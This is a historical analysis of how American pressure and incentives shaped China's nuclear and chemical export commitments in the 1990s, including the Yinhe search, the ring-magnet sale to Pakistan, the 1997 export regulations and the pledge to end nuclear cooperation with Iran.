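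The United States asked China to explain the deal and wanted safeguards on the reactor. The US ambassador in Beijing, James Lilley, raised the issue several times, and two under secretaries of state did so in May and June. The pressure was mostly American. France's foreign minister brought up the reactor on a visit in April, but European officials refused to make their nuclear business with China conditional on China's answer.

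China first denied the press reports. Then, on 30 April, the foreign ministry published an unusually detailed defence. It argued that the 1983 agreement with Algeria predated China's IAEA membership, that Algeria had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, and that a 15-megawatt research reactor could not be for weapons. It also said that Algeria would soon discuss safeguards with the IAEA. Two days later Algeria's ambassador in Washington announced that inspectors could visit once the reactor was complete, and the United States dropped the matter.

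China conceded within days of the story appearing in the American press, but it gave up little, because it kept the contract and Algeria had to admit the inspectors. China's lawyers could argue that its 1984 promise on safeguards did not cover an older contract, but they could hardly object to safeguards in principle.

In November 1991 the *New York Times* reported that Chinese officials had given a copy of the reactor contract to Richard Kennedy, the American ambassador for nonproliferation, in late 1988, but that his office had not translated it or told other departments about it. The article still described the Algerian project as part of an "aggressive and secret Chinese campaign" to export weapons technology.

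Medeiros calls the episode a "classic case" of mutual misunderstanding, which seems fair. The handover is evidence against the American suspicion that China was hiding the deal from Washington, though it does not explain why nobody told the IAEA. Chinese officials complained afterwards that the United States treated any Chinese nuclear sale as a military project, and some in the nuclear industry began to suspect that American companies wanted the market for themselves. Medeiros thinks the affair also hastened internal rules that gave the foreign ministry a role in reviewing large nuclear contracts.

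### What the trade threat achieved over Iran

The MFN debate had its clearest effect the following year, on China's agreement to sell Iran a 20-megawatt research reactor. The sale did not break any promise, because Iran belonged to the NPT, which allows its members to buy civilian nuclear technology, and the IAEA had found no violation there. But the United States believed that Iran had a covert weapons programme and wanted no country to sell it nuclear technology.

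In 1992 Congress passed bills that would have made MFN renewal conditional on changes in Chinese policy, and President George H. W. Bush vetoed them. In late September, just before the House and Senate were due to vote on overriding him, a Chinese nuclear official said that China could not supply the reactor "for technical reasons". American officials told the trade journal *Nucleonics Week* that China would cancel the sale for good if its MFN status was renewed as normal, but would feel free to go ahead if Congress attached conditions. The House voted to override the veto, but the Senate did not have enough votes, so China kept its status without conditions.

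This is good evidence that the threat could stop a sale, although it comes from American officials with an interest in claiming success. It does little to show that the threat changed China's policy, because in 1993 China signed a contract for a far larger deal, the sale of two 300-megawatt power reactors to Iran.

The United States spent the next two years trying to stop that sale. In April 1995 Secretary of State Warren Christopher gave China's foreign minister, Qian Qichen, an intelligence report on Iran's attempts to buy enriched uranium and nuclear components. Qian answered that no international law or agreement prohibited the cooperation. In September he told Christopher that the sale was "suspended for the time being", and officials on both sides discussed how China could get out of it without embarrassment.

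American persuasion may not have been the only reason China retreated from nuclear projects in Iran. In *China's Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*, a briefing for Congress, Kan (2002) mentions several others that analysts have suggested, including Iran's turn to Russian reactors and the concerns of Israel, an important supplier to China's armed forces. Chinese officials also said that Iran could not pay for a plant to convert uranium into the gas that centrifuges use. China had contracted to supply that plant in 1995, the same year it suspended the reactors, and it would have been more useful to a weapons programme than either reactor.

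### The voyage of the *Yinhe*

In the summer of 1993, American intelligence agencies reported that the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship, was carrying two chemicals to Iran: thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas, and thionyl chloride, which is used for nerve gas (Los Angeles Times, *Saudis May Inspect Chinese Cargo Due in Iran*, 1993). China had signed the CWC that January, though the treaty was not yet in force.

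John Tkacik, then the State Department's chief analyst on China, called the information "solid gold" in an interview excerpted in van Heijst's *Spy vs Spy* (2018). He said it went straight to the White House, where Anthony Lake, the national security adviser, was determined to stop the ship. The CIA feared that if the United States told China what it knew, someone would get rid of the evidence. So American diplomats first asked the foreign ministry in general terms whether Chinese law allowed the sale of such a chemical. The ministry replied that selling it to Iran would be illegal. The Americans then waited until the ship had left Chinese waters before making their accusation. Tkacik was speaking from memory eight years later, and his dates do not always match those in the newspapers, but his account explains why the two governments did not settle the matter in port.

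American officials first tried quietly to have the *Yinhe* turned back. In early August China made the dispute public, accused the United States of "bullying" and said that the cargo was paper, metal and machine parts. President Jiang Zemin assured visiting members of Congress that the ship carried no banned chemicals, and China offered an inspection in Dubai, according to The Independent. The ship spent 24 days at sea, followed by US warships and aircraft, while American diplomats lobbied the Gulf states over where it could dock.

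Saudi officials eventually led a search at the port of Dammam, with American experts advising them. The Americans first went to the container they had identified and found toys and ballpoint pens. The searchers then checked the rest of the ship's roughly 600 containers and found neither chemical. The Los Angeles Times reported in *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says* that the State Department admitted in early September that the chemicals were not on board, but called the inconvenience "unfortunate" and did not apologise.

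There are at least three explanations for why the search found no chemicals. Some American officials still believed that the chemicals had been on board at the start and that the crew had unloaded or dumped them on the way. Tkacik could not decide whether China had set a trap or the container had missed the ship.

Hua Di, a former engineer in China's missile programme who had moved to Stanford University, offered the third. In February 1994 he said sources in China had told him that the chemicals were on the original loading list but Chinese customs removed them before the ship sailed. Beijing learned of the shipment only when it intercepted an American agent's message, according to his account in Stanford University News Service's *U.S. caught in its own game playing on arms control, scholar says*. If so, the intelligence was accurate when the agent sent it, and the Chinese government had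 already done what the United States wanted. However, his sources were anonymous, and the story is flattering to Beijing.

### How the failed search changed the argument

China demanded a public apology and $13 million in damages. The foreign ministry called the United States a "self-styled world cop", and *People's Daily* ran a front-page editorial. The Los Angeles Times, in *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship*, noted that officials described the *Yinhe* allegations in the same words they had been using about the American charge that China had sold missile parts to Pakistan. The United States had imposed sanctions over the alleged sale weeks before. China argued that if American intelligence was wrong about the ship, it could be wrong about the missiles too.

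The search also came just before the vote on who would host the 2000 Olympic Games. Beijing badly wanted to host them, but lost the vote later that month. Many members of Congress had opposed its bid. *Beijing becomes bogeyman*, an article in the South China Morning Post, listed the *Yinhe* "fiasco", that opposition, the missile sanctions and renewed calls to revoke MFN status as parts of one worsening quarrel.

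Chinese public opinion of the United States worsened in these years. In polls of young people published by the official newspaper *China Youth Daily*, the share naming the United States as the foreign country they most disliked rose from 31 per cent in October 1994 to 57 per cent in May 1995. Both polls came after the *Yinhe* affair, so they cannot show how much of the hostility it caused, and disputes over Taiwan and human rights also contributed. But the affair was an unusually strong grievance because the United States had admitted that the search of the ship found nothing.

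The effect on Chinese officials is easier to trace. Tkacik recalled that from then on they brought up the *Yinhe* whenever Americans claimed to have intelligence about an export. When the next big accusation came in February 1996, the foreign ministry replied that earlier American charges had eventually been "proved false".

The failure also made American officials more cautious, as Robert Gates, a former CIA director, predicted at the time. Lilley, by then out of government, said the United States had "looked like a bunch of Keystone Kops", a remark quoted in *China Caught Selling Poison Gas Ingredients to Iran*, by the Wisconsin Project, a group that tracks weapons exports. The group thought Washington might now hesitate to confront China again without conclusive evidence.

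### The ring magnets

The next accusation concerned ring magnets, a cheap component of gas centrifuges. These centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it, as a gas, in a tall cylinder at very high speed, and the magnets form part of the bearing that steadies the top of the cylinder. On 5 February 1996 the *Washington Times* reported that a Chinese state company had sold 5,000 of these magnets to the A.Q. Khan Research Laboratory at Kahuta, which was Pakistan's main source of highly enriched uranium for bombs and was not under safeguards.

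The seller was a subsidiary of the China National Nuclear Corporation. Kan reports that the order was worth $70,000, or about $14 a magnet. The State Department later dated the shipments to between late 1994 and mid-1995, while Chinese nuclear officials put the sale in late 1995. China was already a member of the NPT on either date.

The US Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Act of 1994 required sanctions on any country that "wilfully aided or abetted" another in getting a nuclear explosive or unsafeguarded bomb material. The harshest penalty would have cancelled $10 billion in loan guarantees from the Export-Import Bank, a US government agency that helps foreign customers pay for American goods. That was more than 100,000 times the value of the magnets.

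American companies would have suffered too. Boeing sold aircraft to China, and Westinghouse had deals pending with the nuclear corporation whose subsidiary had sold the magnets. The Clinton administration was divided. The CIA director, John Deutch, thought Chinese officials at some level had probably approved the sale, and the defence secretary reportedly agreed. Officials from the Commerce and Treasury departments and the trade representative's office, who also had to consider American exports, objected that there was no solid proof.

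At the end of February Christopher told the bank to suspend new financing for China for a month. The freeze seems to have lasted longer, since Robert Einhorn, a senior State Department official, testified that for three months the government deliberately behaved as if sanctions were in force and approved no loans. Congress was preparing for its yearly MFN debate at the time. In March China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups, so neither government needed another crisis.

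China's foreign ministry dismissed the reports as "rumours". In April, officials of the nuclear corporation admitted the sale but said that the magnets were too crude for centrifuges and that the government had not approved the deal. The diplomats never formally confirmed the sale. In the negotiations, they argued that such a sale would not break any Chinese commitment, because China had not adopted the Zangger Committee's list of controlled nuclear goods and the list did not include ring magnets anyway.

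They had a point about the list, but the NPT forbids a nuclear-weapon state from giving another country any help in building nuclear weapons, and these magnets were made to order for Kahuta. Kan calls the sale an apparent violation of the treaty.

The word "wilfully" gave both governments a way to avoid sanctions. American negotiators spent much of the talks trying to establish whether China's leaders had known of the sale, and the Chinese insisted that their leaders had not. On 10 May the State Department announced that it had no evidence of wilful help by the Chinese government and would impose no sanctions. The next day China's foreign ministry said publicly that China did not assist nuclear facilities outside safeguards. China also reaffirmed its existing commitments and agreed to discuss export controls with the United States.

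### What the pledge of May 1996 left vague

The pledge closed a gap in China's earlier promises. The 1984 promise covered only nuclear goods, so China could still supply a bomb plant with items that did not count as nuclear, such as magnets or furnaces. The new rule restricted exports based on where they were going.

However, the public statement did not define "assistance" or mention magnets. English versions of it differ on whether China "does not" or "will not" help such facilities. Much the same ambiguity in Zhao Ziyang's 1984 toast had bothered American officials. The State Department said China had confirmed in private messages that the pledge covered ring magnets and other dual-use goods. But one senior US official said, "I cannot promise you that their definition of assistance is the same as ours."

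The pledge also allowed legitimate cooperation with Pakistan, including the safeguarded power reactor that China was building at Chashma. Pakistan was building an unsafeguarded plant for extracting plutonium at the same site, reportedly with Chinese help. American officials worried that equipment could move from one project to the other, and that scientists who met to discuss the reactor could also discuss warheads.

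In October 1996 the *Washington Times* described a CIA report that the company behind the magnet sale had also sold Pakistan a special furnace and diagnostic equipment, and that Chinese technicians were preparing to install them in September. The State Department said it had not concluded that China had broken its promise, but did not say whether the goods had arrived before or after 11 May. Medeiros dates the export to 1995, but even if he is right, installing the equipment in September 1996 would be hard to reconcile with a promise not to assist the plant.

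The agreement did nothing about the 5,000 magnets already in Pakistan, which tested nuclear weapons two years later. It probably affected China's own government more. Foreign ministry officials said privately that they had not known about the sale, and the publicity showed that the ministry could not vouch for what the nuclear companies were doing. According to Medeiros, officials realised that their unpublished internal rules were inadequate and began work on new ones.

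Nichols (1999), in *Understanding China's Nuclear Non-Proliferation Policy*, a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, calls the pledge a direct result of American pressure, made to remove the threat of sanctions. The sequence of events strongly supports her. The pledge came a day after the decision not to impose sanctions and dealt with the kind of facility the two sides had been discussing. Nichols thinks Chinese leaders recalculated the costs but did not change how they saw the world. Medeiros agrees that the threat was effective but thinks it also helped that Chinese officials were already coming to see the value of export controls.

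### Sanctions over chemicals for Iran

On 21 May 1997 the Clinton administration imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies, five Chinese citizens and a Hong Kong company for helping Iran's chemical weapons programme. The United States had raised the same concern over the *Yinhe*, but had not used sanctions then. US intelligence had been watching the trade for more than a year. According to press reports in March 1996, it included chemicals, glass-lined vessels for mixing them and air filters to stop gas from leaking.

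This time American officials said they had no evidence that the Chinese government was involved, and they did not chase a ship. They penalised only the companies and people named, who lost the right to sell to the US government or export to the United States. China had ratified the CWC less than a month before.

The sanctions did not stop all of these sellers. In June 2001 the United States punished one of the two companies again for the same kind of trade with Iran, and in January 2002 it punished one of the five individuals again. Kan observes that the later penalties had no economic effect because the targets had no relevant dealings with the United States. China did extend its chemical export controls in 1998, which Medeiros attributes largely to American influence, but the new rules came after a year of diplomacy that followed the sanctions.

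### When pressure worked

The table compares these disputes. It is an interpretation, especially the column on what China risked, because Chinese leaders did not publish their reasons.

| Dispute | American evidence | Relevant Chinese commitment | What China risked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algerian reactor, 1991 | Satellite images | 1984 promise on safeguards | MFN status | Safeguards agreed |
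| Research reactor for Iran, 1992 | Sale not in dispute | None against it | MFN status | Sale cancelled, larger one signed in 1993 |
| *Yinhe*, 1993 | Intelligence that the search did not confirm | CWC, signed but not in force | Its reputation, mainly | Demand for an apology |
| Power reactors for Iran, 1995 | Sale not in dispute | None against it | Relations with Washington | Sale suspended |
| Ring magnets, 1996 | Intelligence, then the seller's admission | 1984 promise and the NPT | $10 billion in export credits | New public pledge |
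| Chemical sales to Iran, 1997 | Intelligence, mostly unpublished | CWC, just ratified | The named sellers' US trade | Some sellers carried on |

China made its clearest new commitments over Algeria and the magnets. In both cases American officials had good evidence of a particular act and could say that it conflicted with a rule China already accepted. China disputed whether the rule applied, but it could settle the dispute by interpreting its own promise more broadly. But ending all nuclear trade with Iran would have meant accepting an American judgement about a country in good standing under the NPT, and China was willing to give up only individual deals.

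The *Yinhe* dispute shows how much US pressure depended on evidence. China's foreign ministry had already said that selling the chemicals to Iran would be illegal, so the Americans had a specific charge and an accepted rule, but the rule didn't help them once the search found none of the chemicals. Hua thought that Washington should have alerted China privately instead of complaining in public once the ship was at sea. But publicity alone can't explain why the confrontation failed, because the Algerian reactor and the magnets were in the newspapers too. In those disputes, however, China could make concessions without admitting wrongdoing, because Algeria announced the inspections and the United States accepted that Beijing had not known about the magnets.

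The chemical sanctions suggest that good evidence and an accepted rule were not enough either. The sanctions threatened a few traders who had little business to lose. The magnet dispute threatened credit for the whole country, so it got the attention of people who could give orders to the nuclear industry.

A smaller case in early 1998 followed the same pattern. US intelligence learned that the Chinese company that had sold the magnets was negotiating to supply an Iranian nuclear centre with hundreds of tons of a chemical used in preparing uranium for enrichment, using false documents about the buyer. China had promised only three months earlier not to begin any new nuclear cooperation with Iran. The United States protested, and Beijing reportedly stopped the sale.

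## The nuclear trade agreement and China's first written export controls

Besides threatening penalties, the United States could offer China access to American reactors and fuel, which China had wanted for years. Under the 1985 nuclear cooperation agreement, American companies could sell them to China once the president certified to Congress that China's nonproliferation policy was sound. No president did so until January 1998. In the preceding year and a half, American negotiators used the prospect of certification to obtain a series of new commitments from China, including its first public regulations on nuclear exports.

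### A signed agreement that nobody could use

*U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (Kan and Holt, 2007) traces the agreement to the economic reforms China began in 1978. China planned to have 10,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 2000, about 5 per cent of its generating capacity, and meant to buy the reactors abroad. A 1985 newspaper estimate put the purchases at $10–20 billion.

The talks were difficult partly because US law required China to get American consent before reprocessing the fuel, which separates out plutonium. China saw the requirement as an infringement of its sovereignty but eventually agreed to it, and the United States promised not to use its veto to hold back China's nuclear industry for commercial reasons.

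President Reagan watched officials initial the agreement in Beijing in April 1984, but he did not send it to Congress until July 1985. By then Senator Alan Cranston had reported that Chinese technicians were at a suspected nuclear weapons site in Pakistan. The administration told members of Congress it had new written assurances from China but would not release them.

Congress let the agreement stand but made it unusable. In December 1985 it passed a resolution that barred any sales until the president had certified China's policy and practices, sent Congress a report and waited 30 days while Congress was in session. Medeiros says that successive presidents were unwilling to give Congress the assurances it wanted. A February 1990 law, enacted after the Tiananmen killings, suspended nuclear cooperation and required a further certification.

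### What the United States asked for

The two governments became interested in the agreement again in the summer of 1995, when Hazel O'Leary, the US energy secretary, visited Beijing and nuclear industry officials from both countries discussed working together. American reactor companies had few prospects at home and were lobbying Congress to open the Chinese market. The State Department waited until China had made its pledge of May 1996 on unsafeguarded facilities, then began talks the following month. According to Medeiros, the Americans set four conditions for certification:

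- China had to end all help to Pakistan's unsafeguarded nuclear facilities and to its work on nuclear explosives.
- China had to join multilateral export control groups.
- China had to set up an effective system of controls on nuclear and dual-use exports.
- China had to curtail its nuclear cooperation with Iran, even where the projects were under safeguards.

Only the condition on Pakistan had much basis in a treaty China had joined, because the NPT already barred China from helping another country build nuclear weapons.

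### From internal decrees to public regulations

China had very little export control law to build on. A general trade law of 1984 let the government ban exports that endangered national security, but officials seldom used it against proliferation. Foreign ministry officials told Medeiros that they controlled nuclear exports through unpublished internal decrees. These decrees did not cover dual-use goods, refer to any international control list or set penalties. Many companies also habitually treated government regulations as general guidance.

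The regulator was also not independent of the exporter. The China Atomic Energy Agency, which oversaw safeguards, was part of the China National Nuclear Corporation, and senior officials were known to carry business cards for both. The government had turned the nuclear ministry into a corporation in 1988 so that it would depend less on state money, which gave these officials a reason to sell abroad.

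In May 1997 the State Council, China's cabinet, sent ministries and companies a circular on enforcing nuclear export policy. It allowed only the nuclear corporation and other designated companies to export nuclear goods, and required buyers to give assurances about how they would use them. The circular also covered visits by technicians and exchanges of technical information. Medeiros says the Americans had specifically asked for these to be covered, and he links the request to their worries about Pakistan's bomb programme. In June China published a control list identical to that of the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

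The Americans welcomed the circular but pressed for detailed, public regulations. Premier Li Peng issued them on 10 September 1997.

The September regulations set out what Chinese exporters had to do, whereas a pledge only states a government's intentions to other governments. They included a control list, and a company had to apply for a licence to export anything on it. The foreign ministry, the trade ministry and the atomic energy agency were responsible for reviewing applications. This allowed the foreign ministry, whose officials said they had not known about the ring magnets sold to Pakistan, to examine a sale before the goods left. Companies that ignored the rules faced civil and criminal penalties, whereas China's earlier pledges to the United States had specified no punishment for the company responsible.

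The regulations still left gaps. Their list covered goods specific to nuclear work and did not include ring magnets. The international lists treat the bearing that contains such magnets as a dual-use item, and China did not issue detailed rules on dual-use nuclear goods until nine months later. Until then, officials could have stopped another sale like the one to Pakistan only under the State Council's general controls or a clause that let them cancel an export if they saw a danger of proliferation. Kan also notes that these were regulations issued by the executive, not a law.

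### Joining the Zangger Committee

China joined the Zangger Committee on 16 October 1997 in response to the American condition on export control groups. Of these groups, it was the one for which China had to give up the least, because members could keep selling reactors to Pakistan. Medeiros writes that China met all four American conditions, but the Americans seem to have settled for a modest interpretation of this one.

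China's statement on joining the committee may have mattered more to the United States than the membership itself. In it, China publicly claimed the power to refuse exports that were not on any list. It also prohibited exchanges of nuclear weapons technology and information with other countries, although American officials understood that this did not apply to the established nuclear powers, such as Russia. Finally, China promised not to help unsafeguarded facilities or any activity related to nuclear explosives. The pledge of May 1996 had covered only facilities, so Chinese weapons scientists could have argued that it did not stop them from talking to Pakistani colleagues.

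Such contact probably did not end entirely. Kan notes that, according to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, Chinese organisations still had "some contacts" with Pakistan's weapons programme in 1998. The agency did not say what the two sides had discussed or whether Beijing knew.

In the statement, China also pledged to issue regulations on dual-use nuclear goods by July 1998. Medeiros considers it very unusual for the Chinese government to commit itself to a date.

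### Ending nuclear cooperation with Iran

China resisted the condition on Iran most. The two countries had signed a broad nuclear protocol in June 1985, a month before Reagan sent the US-China agreement to Congress. In the following years China trained Iranian staff, helped look for uranium and supplied several small research reactors. A US government report quoted by Medeiros concluded that these reactors posed no direct risk, because they made no significant amount of plutonium, but that Iranian engineers could learn something from them about designing larger ones.

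China had also damaged its credibility about nuclear deals with Iran. In July 1991 an official at its Washington embassy wrote to the *Washington Post* that China had "struck no nuclear deals with Iran". Four months later the foreign ministry described contracts that Chinese and Iranian companies had signed in 1989 and 1991. This helps explain why the Americans wanted the new undertaking in writing.

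By 1997 the largest projects were already in doubt. China had backed out of the research reactor sale and suspended the sale of the two power reactors, and its officials had indicated that China would not supply the uranium conversion plant. In August 1997 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said publicly that a Chinese vice premier had told him the power reactors were cancelled. So the United States was asking China partly to confirm decisions it had already made and partly to make a new promise about the future.

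Foreign Minister Qian Qichen made that promise in a confidential letter to Secretary of State Madeleine Albright on the eve of President Jiang Zemin's summit with President Clinton in Washington on 29 October 1997. China would not begin any new nuclear cooperation with Iran and would finish only two projects, a small research reactor and a factory for the zirconium tubes that hold reactor fuel. American officials considered both harmless. Medeiros adds that China agreed at the summit to cancel the power reactors and the conversion plant.

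The NPT did not require China to do any of this, because it allows civilian nuclear trade under safeguards and Iran was a member. Some American officials argued that Iran was secretly breaking its promise not to seek the bomb and had therefore lost its claim to civilian technology. If they were right, suppliers had good reason to stop, but the IAEA had inspected Iran repeatedly, including two special visits to sites that Iran had not declared, without reporting a violation. Qian's letter ruled out all new nuclear projects with Iran, including peaceful ones. *Rebuilding Bilateral Consensus* (Medeiros 2001) describes the pledge as going beyond international nonproliferation standards.

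China had reasons not to make the promise. It had recently become a net importer of oil and wanted good relations with Iran, a large producer. It also hoped that Iran would limit its religious influence among separatist Muslims in Xinjiang, in China's far west. Some people in the Chinese military and defence industry thought that Jiang was making concessions and getting nothing in return. The officers among them particularly disliked another promise from the same summit, to stop selling anti-ship cruise missiles to Iran, because none of China's existing missile commitments covered those weapons.

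Sources disagree about how well China kept its nuclear promise. Medeiros writes that the CIA's regular reports confirmed China's compliance from 1997 to 2001. Kan compared successive reports and found that the one published in February 2001 omitted the earlier statement that the pledge appeared to be holding. The January 2002 report mentioned "some interactions" that raised questions about China's commitment. According to a press report Kan cites, Robert Einhorn of the State Department told members of Congress that China had given Iran a blueprint for the conversion plant before cancelling the deal. China evidently gave up the large contracts, but Iran may still have gained something from them.

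### Certification and the rules on dual-use goods

Clinton signed the certifications on 12 January 1998 and waived one of the sanctions that Congress had imposed after Tiananmen. Congress then had until 18 March to review the decision.

An attempted sale to Iran tested China's promise during the review. A Chinese company had tried that winter to sell hydrogen fluoride, which is used to process uranium, and the attempt became public after a closed Senate hearing on 12 March, six days before the review ended. The administration replied that Beijing had stopped the sale when asked and that the chemical was not on a nuclear control list. Congress did not block the agreement, which took effect almost 13 years after Reagan submitted it.

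China issued its regulations on dual-use nuclear goods on 17 June 1998, two weeks before its own deadline. By then the United States had already put the agreement into effect and could no longer withhold certification. That counts against the view that China did only what it had to do to get the agreement. However, Clinton was due in Beijing for a second summit at the end of June, so China still had a reason to please the United States. India and Pakistan had also tested nuclear weapons in May, and on 6 June the UN Security Council, with China's support, asked all states to prevent exports to the two countries' weapons programmes. These events may have affected the exact date, but China had promised the regulations the previous October.

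A domestic reform that year made the new rules easier to enforce. Zhu Rongji moved the atomic energy agency out of the nuclear corporation, so the officials who checked nuclear exports no longer worked for the main exporter. The Americans had asked for an effective control system, but Medeiros presents this change as part of Zhu's effort to separate government from business across the economy.

### Whether the bargain caused the regulations

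Medeiros calls the nuclear cooperation agreement "instrumental" in expanding China's export controls. But in his table he rates American influence on the regulations and on China's entry into the Zangger Committee as only "supportive", because those changes were already in progress. He rates American influence as "major" for the ban on nuclear cooperation with Iran and for China's missile commitments.

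The weaker rating for the regulations fits his evidence that Chinese officials started working on new rules because of the ring magnet affair and continued for the next year and a half. They had a reason to do so even if China never bought an American reactor, because one small sale had nearly cost the country billions of dollars in credits.

But the United States influenced the drafting. American accusations had exposed the weakness of the old rules, and in May 1996 China had agreed to discuss export controls with American officials as part of the settlement. The talks on nuclear trade began the next month. For most of the period, China was therefore drafting its rules while negotiating with the United States, so it is hard to say what it would have produced alone.

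The bargain most likely affected the form of the rules. The May circular was an internal document, and China might well have stopped there if the Americans had not asked for public regulations. The rules also covered technicians' visits, as the Americans had requested. The summit gave the Chinese government a reason to finish the regulations by the autumn of 1997.

China's chemical regulations are a useful comparison because they did not result from such a bargain. China issued them in December 1995, before the nuclear ones, to prepare for ratifying the CWC, which, unlike the NPT, calls for national controls. In his table, Medeiros credits the United States with no influence on these rules, but elsewhere he writes that American pressure may have affected how quickly and how widely China controlled chemical exports.

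The comparison suggests that China did not need an American reward to write export controls when a treaty it had chosen to join called for them. The nuclear treaty did not call for such controls, so the embarrassment over the magnets and the American offer may have given China a reason to write them. But chemical controls probably also met less resistance from the start, because China had supported chemical disarmament since the 1970s and its troops had suffered Japanese gas attacks.

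### Trade or the summit

The Chinese nuclear industry's desire for American reactors is a less plausible explanation for the rules in 1997 than it would have been in the 1980s, though it is a simpler one. In the 1980s, China was short of both electricity and nuclear experience, and the agreement was expected to help. By 1997, China had bought reactors from France, Canada and Russia and was having trouble fitting the different designs into one industry, and American reactors would have added another. Chinese specialists also feared that the United States would use China to try out its newest models, since American companies had not built a reactor at home for years and had no working example to show them.

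Some of this evidence comes from Medeiros's interviews with nuclear officials in 2000, three years after the bargain. By then China had cut back its plans for new plants and Zhu was telling the industry to save money, so the officials may have been keener in 1997. But China could already buy reactors elsewhere in 1997, which made the American offer worth much less to it than in 1985.

Medeiros concludes that Jiang wanted a successful summit more than he wanted reactors. No Chinese leader had made a state visit to the United States since 1985, and the two countries had come close to a military confrontation over Taiwan in 1996. Both governments hoped to announce a "constructive strategic partnership". The nuclear agreement was one of the few large items ready to announce, and Clinton needed it to show that his policy of engagement brought results. Kan and Holt observe that the two countries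 had timed the agreement's main steps to high-level visits, beginning with Reagan's trip to Beijing in 1984.

Jiang was also in a stronger position to overrule objections than he had been a year earlier. Deng Xiaoping had died in February, and at a party congress in September Jiang had removed a leading rival, Qiao Shi. The foreign ministry officials whom Medeiros interviewed said that China made its concessions because of the political benefits it expected. These officials had negotiated the deal and had some interest in presenting it as statesmanship, but the timing supports their account, since the regulations, the entry into the Zangger Committee and the letter on Iran all came within the seven weeks before the summit.

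This account explains the undertaking on Iran better than it explains the regulations. China had refused for years to end its nuclear trade with Iran and had no treaty duty to do so, so it is hard to imagine China making the promise without the summit. The regulations also served China's own purposes. The article *The Evolution of China's Nonproliferation Policy since the 1990s* attributes China's export controls to a combination of growing recognition of the danger of proliferation, concern for its image, interest in stable relations with the United States, and American policy.

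The regulations were likely to be more durable than the promise on Iran because they created offices and procedures that would continue to operate if relations with Washington soured. China made that promise in a private letter to one government, and Medeiros found that Chinese officials considered such pledges political, to be kept as long as relations were good.

### What American companies sold

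For several years American companies sold China very little under the agreement. By 2002 China had not bought any American reactors, according to Medeiros. It had bought only equipment such as steam generators for plants of other designs. Nuclear power supplied about 1 per cent of China's electricity in 1999, far less than its planners had expected when they first sought the agreement.

Demand recovered when China planned a new round of construction. In April 2004 Vice President Dick Cheney visited Beijing and discussed Chinese plans for 24 to 30 new reactors by 2020, at about $1.5 billion each. In February 2005 Westinghouse bid for four of them with US government support. That June the House of Representatives voted 313 to 114 to stop the Export-Import Bank from financing nuclear projects in China, but House and Senate negotiators dropped the ban from the final bill.

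Westinghouse signed the contract in July 2007, more than nine years after Clinton's certification. It agreed to supply four AP1000 reactors, its most advanced model, for an announced $8 billion. The 2015 edition of the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* cites a law firm representing the nuclear industry, which estimates that about 30 per cent of the work took place in the United States and that it directly supported some 8,000 jobs. Toshiba of Japan already owned most of Westinghouse when the contract was signed.

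China also obtained the technology, because Westinghouse agreed to teach Chinese companies to build the reactor. Westinghouse acknowledged that American suppliers would get a smaller share of later plants. The same thing had happened in South Korea, where American companies at first supplied parts worth several hundred million dollars for each reactor, but only about $100 million by 2006.

By August 2015 the four reactors were under construction and China had developed a larger version of the design. The contract allowed China to sell this version to any country except the United States and Japan, subject to US export control law. The Congressional Research Service thought the transfer was probably crucial to China's plans to export reactors. It warned that such sales could create new proliferation risks, particularly if China sold to countries without nuclear power that then wanted to enrich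 uranium or reprocess fuel themselves.

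## How Chinese officials and experts learned arms control

To write the export regulations of 1997 and 1998, China needed people who could read a foreign control list and judge which goods mattered. It had few such people when it joined the Conference on Disarmament in 1980. By 2002, according to Medeiros, hundreds of Chinese diplomats, officers, scientists and academics worked on arms control or nonproliferation. One explanation for China's change of policy is that these specialists came to see proliferation as a danger and persuaded the leadership of this. But they could also have helped the leadership pursue its old aims more skilfully.

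### Learning and adaptation

Alastair Iain Johnston's "Learning versus Adaptation" (*The China Journal*, January 1996) distinguishes learning, a change in what decision-makers believe or want, from adaptation, a change of tactics while their beliefs and aims stay the same. For example, if China refuses to sell a friendly country equipment for enriching uranium, its leaders have learned if they refuse because they now think another nuclear power would make China less safe, but have adapted if they refuse only because the United States is threatening sanctions.

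China could sign the same treaties whether its officials had learned or only adapted, so its signatures don't show which happened. Better evidence is what Chinese specialists wrote before foreigners pressed them, whether officials closed loopholes that nobody had complained about, and above all whether China kept its promises once the threat or reward had gone. A government that had only adapted would probably resume sales when it thought it could do so safely.

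Johnston concluded that most of the change up to then was adaptation. In his view, Chinese policymakers still thought of security as a contest among self-interested states, and had joined agreements that required little sacrifice and spared them the embarrassment of staying out. He was writing before China stopped testing nuclear weapons, so the article does not cover the commitment that required the most sacrifice. He later argued that China signed the test ban because it wanted other states' approval, which would not require policymakers to have learned anything about the dangers of proliferation either.

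In *Prospects for Chinese Nuclear Force Modernization* (2009), a 1990s article that Cambridge University Press later put online, Johnston estimated that China had the technical capacity to make its nuclear forces two to three times larger. He also identified trends in Chinese thinking about nuclear doctrine that would justify this expansion. Some strategists were apparently finding reasons for a bigger arsenal while diplomats were negotiating limits.

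### From five officials to a department

Medeiros's account implies a chain of causes. Treaty talks and American complaints raised questions that Chinese ministries could not answer, so the ministries hired and trained people who could. Those people began to advise on decisions, and the government then had the staff to write export rules and check sales against them.

China first needed arms control expertise for its diplomacy at the United Nations. It took part in the General Assembly's special session on disarmament in 1978 and joined the Conference on Disarmament two years later. Its delegates had to respond to other governments' proposals, such as those on chemical weapons, and Beijing had to tell them what to say. In 1982 the foreign ministry created a disarmament division of five officials, who knew about international organisations in general. In 1983 it appointed Qian Jiadong as its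 first disarmament ambassador. He had no experience of arms control, but he had been a secretary to Zhou Enlai and senior leaders trusted him. Sha Zukang, later China's ambassador in the test ban talks, worked in the division in the 1980s.

The diplomats also needed technical advice, which they got from the defence establishment. The PLA's General Staff began sending intelligence officers to Geneva around 1982, at first to learn about arms control and report home. More than twenty had served there by the time Medeiros wrote. In 1983 the research centre of the commission that ran China's defence industries formed a working group of three to five people and began sending its staff to Geneva in rotation. A retired diplomat told Medeiros that his first trip to Geneva was also the first time he met people from the PLA and the defence industries who worked on arms control.

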